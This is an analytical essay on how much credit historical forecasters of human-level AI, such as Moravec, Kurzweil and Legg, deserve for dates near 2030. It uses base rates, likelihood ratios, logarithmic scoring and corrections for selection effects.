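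David Waltz worked at Thinking Machines, which built the Connection Machine, a computer he thought was probably the fastest in the world. Waltz (1988), in *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, calculated that the best Connection Machine $20 million could buy would have one four-millionth of the brain's processing power. If computers became a thousand times faster every ten years, as an American military programme intended, $20 million would buy processing power equal to the brain's by 2012. Enough memory to match a brain would have cost about $20 trillion, and if the price fell tenfold every five years, it wouldn't reach $20 million until around 2017.

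Waltz did not think the machine would then be intelligent. He expected the software to take until "well beyond 2017". After that, the machine might need about twenty years to grow up, as a person does, and researchers would probably have to try more than once. AI Impacts summarises this as perhaps another twenty years after 2017, but twenty years is closer to a minimum in Waltz's original.

The table leaves out repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, as AI Impacts does, and scores the rest on the stricter definitions.

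| Forecast | Human-level AI due | Lag in years | Late 2026 | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1970 | About 1994, give or take ten years | 24 | Miss | Quotation in Muehlhauser |
| Moravec, 1978 | About 1988 | 10 | Miss | Original |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | 1996 to 2050 | 11 to 65 | Open | AI Impacts |
| Moravec, 1988 | 2028 | 40 | Open | Publisher's description |
| Waltz, 1988 | 2037 or later | 49 or more | Open | Original |
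| Vinge, 1993 | Before 2023 | Under 30 | Miss | AI Impacts |
| Eder, 1993 | 2035 | 42 | Open | AI Impacts |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | 2021 | 25 | Miss | AI Impacts |
| Bostrom, 1997 | By 2033 | Up to 36 | Open | AI Impacts |
| Moravec, 1998 | 2038 | 40 | Open | Original |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2029 | 30 | Open | Quotation in Armstrong and Sotala |
| Legg, 2009 | 2028 | 19 | Open | AI Impacts |
| Hutter, 2012 | The 2030s or soon after | Roughly 20 to 30 | Open | AI Impacts |
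| Drum, 2013 | About 2040 | 27 | Open | AI Impacts |
| Sutton, 2015 | Even odds by 2040 | 25 | Open | AI Impacts |

Four of the fifteen forecasts have failed, or five of sixteen if we include Moravec's forecast of about 1980 for the year 2000. Five of the fifteen give a date within five years of 2030: Moravec's from 1988, Eder's, Bostrom's, Kurzweil's and Legg's. So if human-level AI arrives around 2030, about a third of the known hardware-based forecasts would count as hits. Three of those five come from the three forecasters who get the praise.

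If human-level AI arrives in 2032, Eder's forecast of 2035 will have been as close as Kurzweil's forecast of 2029, and Eder made his several years earlier. But computing power was only half of his argument. The other half was that the human population was growing along a curve that pointed to a singularity at about the same date, when population growth had actually been slowing since the 1960s.

A few of the entries are debatable. Vinge's forecast of less than thirty years is a miss only if he meant it as a deadline. Bostrom called superintelligence plausible in the first third of the century, and in 2008 he added that he put the probability at no more than half. If he meant a deadline, his date is 2033, but Armstrong's midpoint rule would make it 2017 and remove him from the list of possible hits. AI Impacts' summary of Solomonoff implies a range of 1996 to 2050 for a machine close to human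 problem-solving in some technical professions, whereas another reading of the same paper gives roughly 2022 to 2076. Both ranges include 2030, but neither midpoint is within five years of it.

Legg's place in the table is also debatable. AI Impacts says his 2009 forecast rested on what remained to be done in neuroscience and AI, and does not mention hardware. He belongs here because he adopted Kurzweil's belief in exponential computing growth.

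### The people who are missing

Both pools come from a fairly small network of people. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts in AI Impacts' cleaned set by source. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 were by a close circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, largely through mailing lists, and 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together, these three groups account for about 70% of the set. The collectors were working for MIRI, whose co-founder Yudkowsky was active on one of those mailing lists, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created. Muehlhauser suspects that collectors with friends in machine learning might have gathered a fairly different set. So we know that dates around 2030 were common in this circle, but we know less about what everyone else predicted.

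The gaps are worst for the years when Moravec was writing. Between 1971 and 1992 the collectors found only three forecasts by individuals, two by Moravec and one by Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power. Solomonoff's 1985 forecast isn't among them, although AI Impacts has him on its other list. Muehlhauser came across several more missing forecasts while reading, and expected a longer search to turn up many others.

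Forgotten failures affect the credit for a hit in two opposite ways. If many people named dates like 1990 or 2005, then dates near 2030 were rarer than the surviving records suggest, and a forecaster we picked out in advance deserves more credit for naming one. But every forgotten forecast was also another chance for someone to be right by luck, so it is less surprising that at least one forecaster had a hit.

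People who doubted that AI was near often gave no date, so a pool of dated forecasts leaves them out. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than us were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Muehlhauser thinks Shannon's expectations look reasonable in hindsight.

The pool may also contain predictions wrongly counted as failures. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". People still cite this as the classic example of AI hype, but Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser lists enough other mistakes in the article (it calls Alan Turing "Ronald") to make the denial believable. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in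 the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that need flexibility or dealing with others face to face, so he may not have meant human-level AI.

### What people say when someone asks them

People choose whether to make public forecasts, and a researcher who expects AI in ten years has more reason to announce it than one who expects it in eighty, because the earlier date is more exciting. Surveys also reach people who would never have volunteered a date. If early dates are over-represented in public forecasts, surveys should give later ones.

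AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. Three surveys gave later medians than the statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years. One gave a median two years earlier, and the other three fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts puts the difference on the order of a decade. The four surveys with a definite difference average just under ten years, but only about five without the 23-year difference, which comes from a poll of 26 technologists. The real gap could be wider than these comparisons suggest, because survey respondents give the year in which they think AI becomes likely, while people making public statements may only mention some later year they happened to be discussing.

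The number of people in a survey can also make the pool of forecasts look misleadingly large. AI Impacts' *Predictions of Human-Level AI Timelines* (2015) counts about 1,300 public predictions, including surveys, and finds that medians since 2000 mostly lie between 2030 and 2055. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* reports that one blogger's poll of his readers had 888 respondents, enough to account for about two thirds of that total.

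In the oldest survey, from 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence answered questions about its future. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the results. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes the answers as split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. Muehlhauser gives the shares as 27%, 32% and 42%.

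These people had very different expectations from the people whose forecasts we remember. AI Impacts' set has six public statements from before 1980, and all six have lags shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each were equally likely to fall on either side of the median, the chance of that would be (1/2)^6, or 1.6%. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares the six with Michie's respondents, who were more pessimistic and numbered about ten times as many. The early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism seems to come mainly from the few who published dates.

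When AI Impacts wrote *Michie and overoptimism*, almost three quarters of the answers could still come true. The 50-year answers expired in 2022, so only the answers of more than 50 years, which were the largest group, can still be right. The median answer was 50 years. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, that median will have been six years too early, the forecast Good made in 1970 will have been 34 years too early, and the one Moravec made in 1978 will have been about 40 years too early.

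The typical computer scientist of 1972 may thus turn out to have been closer than any of the famous forecasters of that decade. Nobody praises the respondents for this, perhaps rightly, because the questionnaire apparently offered no choice between 20 and 50 years. Anyone who thought 20 was too soon and 50 about the limit had to choose 50.

### Comparing people who wrote at the same time

A forecaster with no method who always says "about twenty years" would have predicted 2008 in 1988, 2019 in 1999, and 2029 in 2009. The last date is close to Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts, but he would have reached it only by repeating the same answer as time passed.

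The pool should match the year in which a forecaster wrote. For someone writing in 2009, Armstrong and Sotala's band of 16 to 25 years runs from 2025 to 2034. Legg's 2028 falls inside it, but 36% of the forecasts in their data fall in that band, so about one forecaster in three would have landed there too. For someone writing in 1999, the band runs from 2015 to 2024, and Kurzweil's 2029 was five years beyond its end. For someone writing in 1988, it runs from 2004 to 2013. Moravec's 2028 was fifteen years beyond that, so the habit of predicting AI in twenty years doesn't explain his date.

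A pool has to go by dated records, and the one AI Impacts lists for Legg is from 2009. He might object that he had reached his view by about 2001, when the band ended in 2026, which would help him a little.

Without this matching, a difference in when two groups wrote can look like a difference in how well they understood AI. Among the forecasts from before 2000 in AI Impacts' set, the median predicted year is 1988 for AI researchers and 2031 for futurists. Much of that gap may reflect timing, because the AI researchers in that group mostly wrote very early, and forecasters tend to look about equally far ahead whenever they write. AI Impacts found a correlation of only 0.13 between the year a forecast was made and the number of years until its predicted date.

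Matching by year also shrinks the pool, leaving almost nobody for 1988. Moravec's contemporaries were Waltz and, three years earlier, Solomonoff. A scorer can avoid this by matching on the lag instead, asking how often forecasters of any period looked about forty years ahead. Armstrong's revised figures allow a rough answer. If we spread the 42% evenly over its sixty years, a ten-year span outside the popular band contains about 7% of forecasts, compared with about 24% for a span of the same length inside it. The even spread is a crude assumption, but the difference is large enough to affect how much credit a hit deserves.

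Many people made forecasts we can compare with Legg's, and how bold his looks depends on which of them we choose. He gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2028. The AGI researchers who made public forecasts from 2000 onwards had a median of 2033, only five years later. He looks bolder next to the surveys. A 2009 poll of 21 people at an AGI conference had a median of 2040, according to AI Impacts. A 2011 poll of 35 people at a conference on the impact of AI had a median of 2050, and its typical respondent gave human-level AI only a 10% chance by 2028. We know about Legg because he published his date, so the public forecasts are probably the fairer comparison. But they also come from the people most likely to agree with him.

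When a forecaster has given dates more than once, we can also check whether he was following a trend in computing power or habitually predicting the same number of years ahead. The trend reaches the level of the brain in a particular year, so a forecast based on it should keep the same date as time passes. Kurzweil has stayed at 2029 since 1999, and Legg has stayed close to 2028 since 2009. Moravec had the most detailed curves of the three, but in both 1988 and 1998 he expected human equivalence to be forty years away.

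## Calculating what one hit is worth

Suppose a fraction p of the forecasters in a pool have skill. Call the skilled hit rate s and the chance hit rate c. Skilled forecasters who score a hit make up p × s of the pool, and lucky ones make up (1 − p) × c. Among everyone with a hit, the odds that a forecaster has skill are therefore

(p × s) to ((1 − p) × c)

The odds before the hit were p to 1 − p, so the hit multiplied them by s / c, the likelihood ratio. Likewise, a miss multiplies them by (1 − s) / (1 − c).

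Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of forecasters have skill and score a hit 60% of the time, compared with 20% for everyone else. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. In a pool of 1,000, 30 of the 50 skilled forecasters score a hit, as do 190 of the 950 others. If we picked the forecaster out in advance, a hit therefore raises the probability of skill from 5% to 30/220, or about 14%, which still leaves odds of about six to one that the forecaster was lucky. Skilled forecasters also account for 20 of the 780 misses, so a miss lowers the probability of skill to about 2.6%.

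Because s can't exceed 1, the likelihood ratio is at most 1 / c. With a chance hit rate of 20%, even a forecaster who is always right gets a ratio of only 5, which raises a 5% prior to 21%. Raising that prior to 50% takes a ratio of 19, which is possible only if no more than about one in nineteen unskilled forecasters would have scored the same hit.

Experimenters face the same limit. The power of an experiment is the probability that it detects an effect that exists, and its Type I error rate is the probability that it reports one that doesn't. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* divides power by the error rate, just as this section divides the skilled hit rate by the chance hit rate. Researchers typically set the error rate at 5%, so learning only that a result was positive can multiply the odds of a real effect by at most 20.

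There is no such limit on how much a miss can lower the odds that a forecaster is skilled. If skilled forecasters were right 95% of the time and everyone else 20%, a miss would divide those odds by 16. A miss counts more heavily against a forecaster the more reliable we think skilled forecasters are.

The hardware-based forecasts give a rough idea of what the chance hit rate might be. We can remove the five entries by Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg from the fifteen, because those forecasters shouldn't be compared with a pool that contains them. Two of the remaining ten, Eder's and Bostrom's, name a date within five years of 2030, which gives the 20% in the example. But with only ten forecasts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the chance hit rate runs from about 3% to 56%. If the skilled hit rate is 60%, the ratio of skilled to chance hit rates could be anything from about 1 to more than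 20.

Those ten people also reasoned from hardware. If that is a skill, they have it too, so comparing the three famous forecasters with them measures only what the three added beyond that.

### Widening the window

The choice of window changes both hit rates. Suppose that skilled forecasters' predictions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 years, everyone else's follow one with a standard deviation of 20 years, and both curves are centred on the right year. A window of five years either way then gives almost exactly the 60% and 20% used above.

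| Window | Skilled hit rate | Chance hit rate | Likelihood ratio of a hit | 5% prior after a hit | 5% prior after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year either way | 13% | 4% | 3.3 | 15% | 4.5% |
| 5 years either way | 60% | 20% | 3.0 | 14% | 2.6% |
| 10 years either way | 90% | 38% | 2.4 | 11% | 0.8% |
| 20 years either way | 99.9% | 68% | 1.5 | 7% | 0.01% |

With the widest window, two thirds of the unskilled forecasters are right, so a hit is weak evidence of skill. A scorer who widens the window to turn a favourite forecaster's miss into a hit therefore adds little to the case for that forecaster. A miss with the widest window is almost conclusive evidence that a forecaster is unskilled, because skilled forecasters hardly ever miss by that much.

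Narrowing the window helps less than one might expect. Predicting the date to within one year is harder than coming within five for skilled and unskilled forecasters alike, and in this example the ratio can never exceed 20 / 6, or about 3.3. Naming the exact year is worth only slightly more than being a few years out unless skilled forecasters are precise enough to do it often, even though people find it especially impressive.

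### Forecasts that give probabilities

A window suits Kurzweil, who named a year. Legg gave a probability curve, and with a curve the scorer doesn't have to invent a skilled hit rate. If Legg's probabilities are trustworthy, things to which he gives a 50% chance happen about half the time, so his own probability can serve as the skilled hit rate. The probability that the pool gave to the same outcome serves as the chance hit rate:

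likelihood ratio = the forecaster's probability for what happened / the pool's probability for it

*The problem with the Brier score* recommends comparing forecasts this way because it is intuitively reasonable that the better forecast is the one that gave the higher probability to what happened.

Meteorologists and others who grade forecasts often use a version of this called the logarithmic score. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) credits it to I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1952. The penalty is −log f, where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is one point for a probability of 50%, two for 25% and three for 12.5%, so each halving of the probability adds a point.

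Subtracting the forecaster's penalty from the pool's gives the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which Good called the weight of evidence. According to *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), he showed that it is the only measure that both adds up over independent observations and respects the likelihood principle. Under that principle, the evidence in data depends only on how probable each hypothesis made the data. In the base example, a hit is worth log₂ 3, or about 1.6 points. Raising a 5% prior to an even chance takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2 points, so one forecaster would need three independent hits, and hardly anyone lives long enough to get them if each forecast takes thirty years to come due.

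The logarithmic score also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance. If he says 70%, his expected penalty is 0.88 points. If he exaggerates and says 90%, it rises to 1.10, because the penalty is 3.3 points in the 30% of cases in which the event doesn't happen. If he says 100% and the event doesn't happen, the penalty is infinite. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* proves that when two forecasts are equally far from the true probability, the less confident one scores better on average. With a true chance of 70%, for example, a forecast of 60% does slightly better than one of 80%.

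The Brier score, a common alternative, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares the two scores for rare events, where they differ greatly. Suppose one seismologist gives an earthquake a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier penalties are 0.98 and 0.998, which are almost the same. But the first seismologist thought the earthquake ten times as likely, and Bayes' rule uses that ratio. The same applies to anyone who gave human-level AI a small chance of arriving early, when most people gave it a tiny one.

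### Legg's curve

To apply this to Legg, we need his probability and the pool's probability for the same span of years. The decade from 2025 to 2034 is a natural choice because it was 16 to 25 years away for someone writing in 2009, and 36% of the dates Armstrong and Sotala analysed were that far ahead when they were predicted.

Legg's curve is log-normal, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. Counting from 2009, the mode is 16 years ahead and the mean is 19. A log-normal curve has two parameters. One is μ, the logarithm of the median, and the other is σ, which measures the spread. The mode is e^(μ − σ²) and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), so dividing the mean by the mode leaves only the spread:

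19 / 16 = e^(1.5σ²), which gives σ ≈ 0.34

The median, 16 × e^(σ²) or about 17.9 years, again falls close to 2027. The curve puts about 37% of its probability before 2025, 50% from 2025 to 2034, and 14% later. If human-level AI arrives in that decade, the likelihood ratio is 0.50 / 0.36, or about 1.4, which raises a 5% prior to just under 7%. Legg's penalty would then be 1.0 points and the pool's about 1.5. If human-level AI arrives outside that decade, the 5% prior falls to about 4%.

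The ratio is so low because forecasters very often chose a decade about twenty years ahead. Legg gave good reasons for his date, but people with poor reasons or none gave similar dates.

Legg's curve slopes downwards across the decade, so treating the decade as one block hides the differences between years. The next table compares individual years. It spreads the pool's 36% evenly over the ten years, which is only a rough guess at the shape of the pool's curve.

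| Year human-level AI arrives | Legg's probability | Pool's probability | Likelihood ratio | 5% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6.7% | 3.6% | 1.9 | 9% |
| 2028 | 5.9% | 3.6% | 1.6 | 8% |
| 2030 | 4.8% | 3.6% | 1.3 | 7% |
| 2032 | 3.7% | 3.6% | 1.0 | 5% |
| 2034 | 2.7% | 3.6% | 0.75 | 4% |

If human-level AI arrives in 2032, only four years after Legg's mean, his forecast will have done no better than the pool's. If it arrives later, he starts to lose credit, even though most people would probably still say he was about right.

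One assumption behind these results is that Legg already had in mind in 2009 the log-normal curve he described in 2011. This seems reasonable, because he said in 2011 that he was leaving his prediction unchanged, and the 90% interval that Al Fin recorded in 2009 contains about 88% of the curve. An interval that left out 5% of the curve at each end would run from about 2019 to 2040, so the late end of Legg's interval is somewhat early for his curve.

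The probabilities from Legg's interview around 2011 (10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050) matter more because they are much more widely spread. Counting from 2011, 16 to 25 years ahead is 2027 to 2036. A log-normal curve fitted to the interview probabilities puts about 30% in that period, less than the pool's 36%, so an arrival then would count slightly against him (a ratio of 0.8). His published curve, counted from the end of 2011, puts 41% there, which would count slightly in his favor (a ratio of 1.15). Anyone crediting Legg with a hit therefore has to say which of his two forecasts they are using.

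The pool's figure is uncertain as well. With only 95 forecasts, random variation alone could mean the true share is anywhere from about 26% to 46%, and the ratio from 1.1 to 1.9. That range assumes the forecasts were independent, but many of the forecasters had read one another. Using the 34% for the supposed experts would give a ratio of 1.5. Armstrong's revised figures make a bigger difference, because in them only about 24% of forecasts fall in a ten-year span inside the popular band. That makes the ratio about 2, which raises the 5% prior to about 10%.

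Counting dates also only approximates probabilities, because each forecaster was presumably unsure of his own date. A pool that included everyone's doubts would be more spread out, with less probability on any one decade. Surveys can correct for this if they collect ranges. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes a poll from the same year as Legg's forecast, in which participants gave a best guess and confidence intervals for each of several milestones. A scorer could work out how much probability each participant put on 2025 to 2034 and take the average. If the average were 20% (an illustrative figure), Legg's ratio would be 2.5.

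Legg deserves much more credit when compared with a baseline that uses no knowledge of AI. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, published a forecast that relied on historical analogies and deliberately ignored what AI research had achieved. It put the chance of human-level AI by 2036 at about 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. Over the roughly sixteen years it covered, that is about 5% a decade. Legg's 50% is ten times as high. A ratio of ten would raise a 5% prior to about 34%.

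But the pool's 36% is also about seven times that baseline, so Legg shares most of the credit for his factor of ten with everyone who said "about twenty years". Only the remaining factor of 1.4 is specific to him. The pool is therefore the right comparison for deciding whether to listen to Legg in particular, while the low baseline is suited to testing whether AI forecasters as a group beat ignorance.

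### Looking further ahead

In 1988, Moravec forecast human equivalence by 2028, forty years ahead. Far fewer people choose dates that distant than dates in the popular band. Armstrong's revised figures suggest that about 7% of forecasts fall in a typical ten-year span outside the band. If that is the chance hit rate, the likelihood ratio can be at most about 14, compared with about 4 for a span inside the band.

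Moravec wouldn't get the full ratio of 14, because it is harder for a skilled forecaster to be right forty years ahead than twenty. Suppose a skilled forecaster has a 30% chance of coming within five years at that distance, half of what the base example assumed. (This is a guess; nobody has enough forty-year forecasts to measure it.) The ratio is then 0.30 / 0.07, or about 4.3, and a hit raises a 5% prior to 18%. Even if skilled forecasters were right only one time in ten, Moravec's ratio would be about 1.4, the same as Legg's. With the 30% figure, a miss would lower the prior only from 5% to about 4%.

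Kurzweil's comparison group is harder to choose. In 1999 he predicted a date thirty years ahead, just beyond the popular band, so matching him by lag gives a chance hit rate of about 7%, as for Moravec. Matching him by profession is less flattering, because the eight futurists who made forecasts before 2000 had a median date of 2031, close to his 2029. We don't know how many of the eight were within five years of 2029, but if three were, the chance hit rate would be 38% and the ceiling would fall from 14 to less than 3. Kurzweil also gave no probability for his date in his 1999 forecast, so the scorer has to guess the skilled hit rate as well.

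### While the outcome is open

None of these hits has happened yet. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have claimed that AGI is already here, but in September 2026 Legg himself called such claims premature and was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

We can still update on an open forecast. In the base example, the probability of skill will be 13.6% if the forecaster turns out to be right and 2.6% if he turns out to be wrong. If we now think there is a 50% chance that he will be right, we should average the two:

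0.5 × 13.6% + 0.5 × 2.6% ≈ 8%

A forecast that seems to have an even chance of coming true raises a 5% prior to about 8%. Already counting it as a hit would raise the prior to 14%, an increase nearly three times as large.

The probability of skill rises above 5% only because evidence has made a hit look more likely than before. In the base example, 220 of the 1,000 forecasters score a hit, so before any news we should have given this forecaster a 22% chance of one. Using 22% in the average instead of 50% gives exactly 5%, as it should when we have learned nothing. If today's evidence made a hit only 10% likely, the probability of skill would already have fallen to under 4%.

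Forecasts given as curves can also gain or lose credit while we wait. Legg's 2009 curve gave a 50% chance that human-level AI would arrive by the end of 2026. The pool gave about 26%, if we spread Armstrong's revised figures evenly within each band. If we decide at the end of 2026 that it hasn't arrived, Legg will have given that outcome 50% and the pool about 74%. The ratio is roughly two thirds, which lowers a 5% prior to a little over 3%. On this reckoning he is slightly behind the pool at the moment, but an arrival in the next few years would put him ahead again. The ratios in the year-by-year table already account for the wait, because a curve that places half its probability by the end of 2026 has less left for 2028.

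Legg's date looks far more plausible now than it did in 2009, so the decline will seem odd to anyone who has watched AI improve. That improvement is good evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, and we should account for it in the 50% that we put into the average.

### Where the 50% comes from

The average is only as reliable as the probability of a hit that goes into it, and the people we might ask for that probability have often been influenced by the forecaster we are judging. Demis Hassabis's expectation of 2028 or 2029 is weaker support for Legg's date than it appears, because he and Legg founded DeepMind together, and Tom's Guide reports that he admitted using some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AI more seriously. Gwern Branwen describes GPT-3 as vindicating a view he calls the "Moravec-Legg-Kurzweil world". Someone who expects human-level AI around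 2029 because they accept that view can't then use the expectation as fresh evidence that Moravec, Legg and Kurzweil were right.

Inc. Russia reports that Legg has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, after a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics in November, some of which nobody has independently checked. We should look at those results and decide for ourselves how much sooner they make human-level AI likely, rather than use his number. If we put his 65% into the average, the probability that he has skill would rise from 8% to nearly 10%, and he would have improved his own score by becoming more confident.

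A scorer can reduce the problem by estimating what he would expect if the famous forecasters had never published a date. He could base this estimate on measurements of what AI systems can do and on the opinions of people who reached their dates in some other way. Suppose this lowers his probability of a hit from 50% to 35% (again, an illustrative figure). The average then falls from 8% to about 6.4%, which removes more than half of the apparent credit.

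Legg may also have influenced the outcome. When Patel asked him where AI would have been without DeepMind, he replied that the company had probably accelerated progress, but that much of it would have happened before long anyway. If DeepMind's work brought human-level AI forward from 2031 to 2028 (nobody knows whether it did), Legg's forecast would be accurate partly because of his own work. He would deserve credit for helping to build the technology, but his forecast would be weaker evidence that he can predict events he doesn't influence.

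## Correcting for how the forecaster came to notice

In the base example, a hit triples the odds that the forecaster is skilled, but this assumes we chose the forecaster beforehand. Most people who now praise Kurzweil and Legg began to take them seriously because their predicted dates had started to look right. We therefore need to recalculate the factor of 3 for a forecaster we noticed because of the hit.

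### What luck alone produces

AI Impacts' cleaned set has 65 forecasts. If 65 different people had made them independently and without any skill, and each had a 20% chance of a hit, we would expect 65 × 0.2 = 13 hits. The chance of no hits would be 0.8^65, or about one in two million.

Being stricter doesn't help much. Suppose a hit has to fall within a year of the actual date, which brings the chance hit rate down to 4%. Luck still produces 2.6 hits on average, and the chance of at least one is

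1 − 0.96^65 ≈ 93%

The fact that somebody got it right is almost no evidence that anybody can forecast human-level AI. If one of the 65 forecasters had a method that was certain to come within a year, the chance of somebody being right would rise only from 93% to 100%, a likelihood ratio of 1.08. A reader who thought there was a 5% chance that such a method existed should now think there is a 5.4% chance. With the wider window, the ratio is too close to 1 to matter.

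### Hearing about one particular hit

A hit by a particular person still has some value as evidence, and that value does not shrink as the number of forecasters grows.

Suppose we hear about one person, drawn at random from everyone who scored a hit. In the base example's pool of 1,000, skilled forecasters scored 30 of the 220 hits, so the probability that this person has skill is 30/220, or about 14%. The probability is the same in a pool of 10,000, where skilled forecasters score 300 of the 2,200 hits, because the numbers of lucky and skilled people both grow tenfold. It is also the same for a forecaster we picked out in advance who then scored a hit.

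A reader who discovers Kurzweil late is therefore better off than the neighbour in the stock-tip swindle, who would have heard about the same man whether he was an expert or a fraud. If Kurzweil's forecast had looked hopeless by now, the reader would be hearing about somebody else, so she gets some evidence about him from hearing of him at all.

This result depends on hits getting attention at random. If they don't, the odds need one more factor:

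odds of skill = pool's odds × (skilled hit rate / chance hit rate) × (chance that a skilled hitter becomes known / chance that a lucky one does)

If forecasters who were right through skill are twice as likely to become known as those who were right by luck, the 14% rises to 24%. If they are half as likely, it falls to 7%. Both figures are illustrative. It isn't clear whether skill or luck makes AI forecasters more likely to become known. Moravec's charts gave people a reason to keep citing him, and someone with a real method is more likely to have charts. But people also remember forecasters who sound sure of a single year, which is not a sign of skill. Without better information, leaving the last factor at 1 seems reasonable.

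We may hear only about the forecaster who came closest. In a large pool, that forecaster will be almost exactly right, and under the previous section's bell curves, an exactly right date has a likelihood ratio of at most 3.3. Learning that nobody came closer therefore raises a 5% prior to at most about 15%, hardly more than an ordinary hit does.

### The pool's prior

Most of the error comes from the prior. The calculation gives 14% only because it starts from the share of skilled people in the whole pool. A reader who has just heard a famous inventor on the radio rarely starts there. He is more likely to think that someone so well known must understand the subject, and to start at 50%, so the hit raises his estimate to 75%.

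If a forecaster became well known because of a hit, a reader who gives credit for both the hit and the fame counts the hit twice. A reader who starts with a 5% probability that the forecaster is skilled, multiplies the odds by 3 because the date looks right, and multiplies them by 3 again because so many people now admire the forecaster for it, ends up at 32%. Fame earned in some other way is different. Kurzweil was an inventor before he was known for his forecasts, and a scorer may think inventors forecast technology better than most people. But the scorer should then raise the prior for every inventor in the pool, including those who were wrong.

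The size of the pool can matter through the prior. Suppose exactly one of the 65 forecasters has skill. The odds for any one of them are 1 to 64, and a likelihood ratio of 3 turns them into 3 to 64, or about 4.5%. If researchers then find another 65 forgotten forecasts, all by people without skill, the odds become 3 to 129, or about 2.3%. The credit falls because the added forecasters are less skilled on average. Adding 65 equally skilled ones would not have changed it. So a critic can't reduce the credit just by counting forgotten forecasters. He has to argue that they were worse than the ones we remember, which may well be true.

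Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about theories. Barnes (2022), in *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, reports the objection that people who infer a theory's truth from its success commit a base-rate fallacy unless they know what proportion of proposed theories are true.

People seem to be misled by a one-sided sample even when they know it is one-sided. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, asked volunteers to bet on whether a college graduate or a college dropout was more likely to found a billion-dollar company, with a possible one-dollar bonus. One group saw five successful companies, each with a founder who had graduated, while another saw the same companies, each with a co-founder who had dropped out. The researchers told both groups that plenty of opposite examples existed, and made them acknowledge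 it. People who had seen the dropouts were still 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout than people who had seen the graduates.

Lifchits and colleagues also show that if a trait is more common in a representative sample of successes than in the population, people with the trait are more likely to succeed. The three praised forecasters all relied on growing computer power, but they aren't a representative sample of those whose dates now look good. Eder and Bostrom also named dates within five years of 2030, and few people mention them. A reader who wants to use the three as evidence for hardware-based reasoning also needs to know how common it was among all forecasters.

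### Choosing among several dates

Forecasters who give several dates have several chances to be right. If each of three independent dates has a 20% chance of a hit by luck, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. For a skilled forecaster with a 60% chance on each date, it is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 3 for one date to about 1.9 for three. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of dates, assuming the reader knows only that at least one was a hit.

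| Independent dates | At least one hit with skill | At least one hit by luck | Likelihood ratio | 5% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 3.0 | 14% |
| 2 | 84% | 36% | 2.3 | 11% |
| 3 | 94% | 49% | 1.9 | 9% |
| 5 | 99% | 67% | 1.5 | 7% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 89% | 1.1 | 6% |

Unlike the correction for the size of the pool, this one reduces a particular forecaster's credit. If all 65 forecasters in the earlier example had three dates each, about 32 of them would get at least one hit by luck.

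Real forecast dates are seldom independent, so a second date may add little to the period in which a forecaster can be right. Moravec gave 2038 in a 1998 forecast and 2040 in a 1999 one. If a forecast counts as correct within five years either way, the later one adds only two years to that period. His 2028 and 2038 dates have windows of 2023 to 2033 and 2033 to 2043, which together cover two decades.

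A scorer who tries several definitions or time windows gives a prediction extra chances to count as correct, even if the forecaster gave only one date. The table's arithmetic applies to these chances too, although nobody can say exactly how many independent tries a flexible definition equals.

### Counting every hit

Suppose somebody checks the whole pool of 65 after human-level AI has arrived and finds 20 hits, when 13 would be expected by luck. If nobody had skill and everybody chose independently, the chance of 20 or more hits would be about 2.6%. Finding 20 would therefore be some evidence that some forecasters had skill, which no single hit in the pool could provide.

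The count would also provide a prior. With hit rates of 60% and 20%, we can ask what fraction p of skilled forecasters would lead us to expect 20 hits:

65 × (0.6p + 0.2(1 − p)) = 20, which gives p ≈ 27%

That is about 17 or 18 skilled people, who would account for roughly half of the hits, so a forecaster picked from the hitters would be slightly more likely than not to be skilled. If the count were 13 instead, the best estimate of p would be zero, and the famous hitter would deserve no more credit than the other twelve. These estimates are rough because, with only 65 forecasts, 20 hits would be compatible with anything from no skilled forecasters to a little over half.

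The expected 13 also has to come from data other than the dates we are counting. The 20% in the base example came from two forecasters out of ten who named a date within five years of 2030. If we test that rate on the same ten forecasters, we will find the expected two, regardless of their skill. A proper baseline would have to describe what people without skill do, perhaps based on how many years ahead forecasters in other decades set their dates, whatever calendar years those were.

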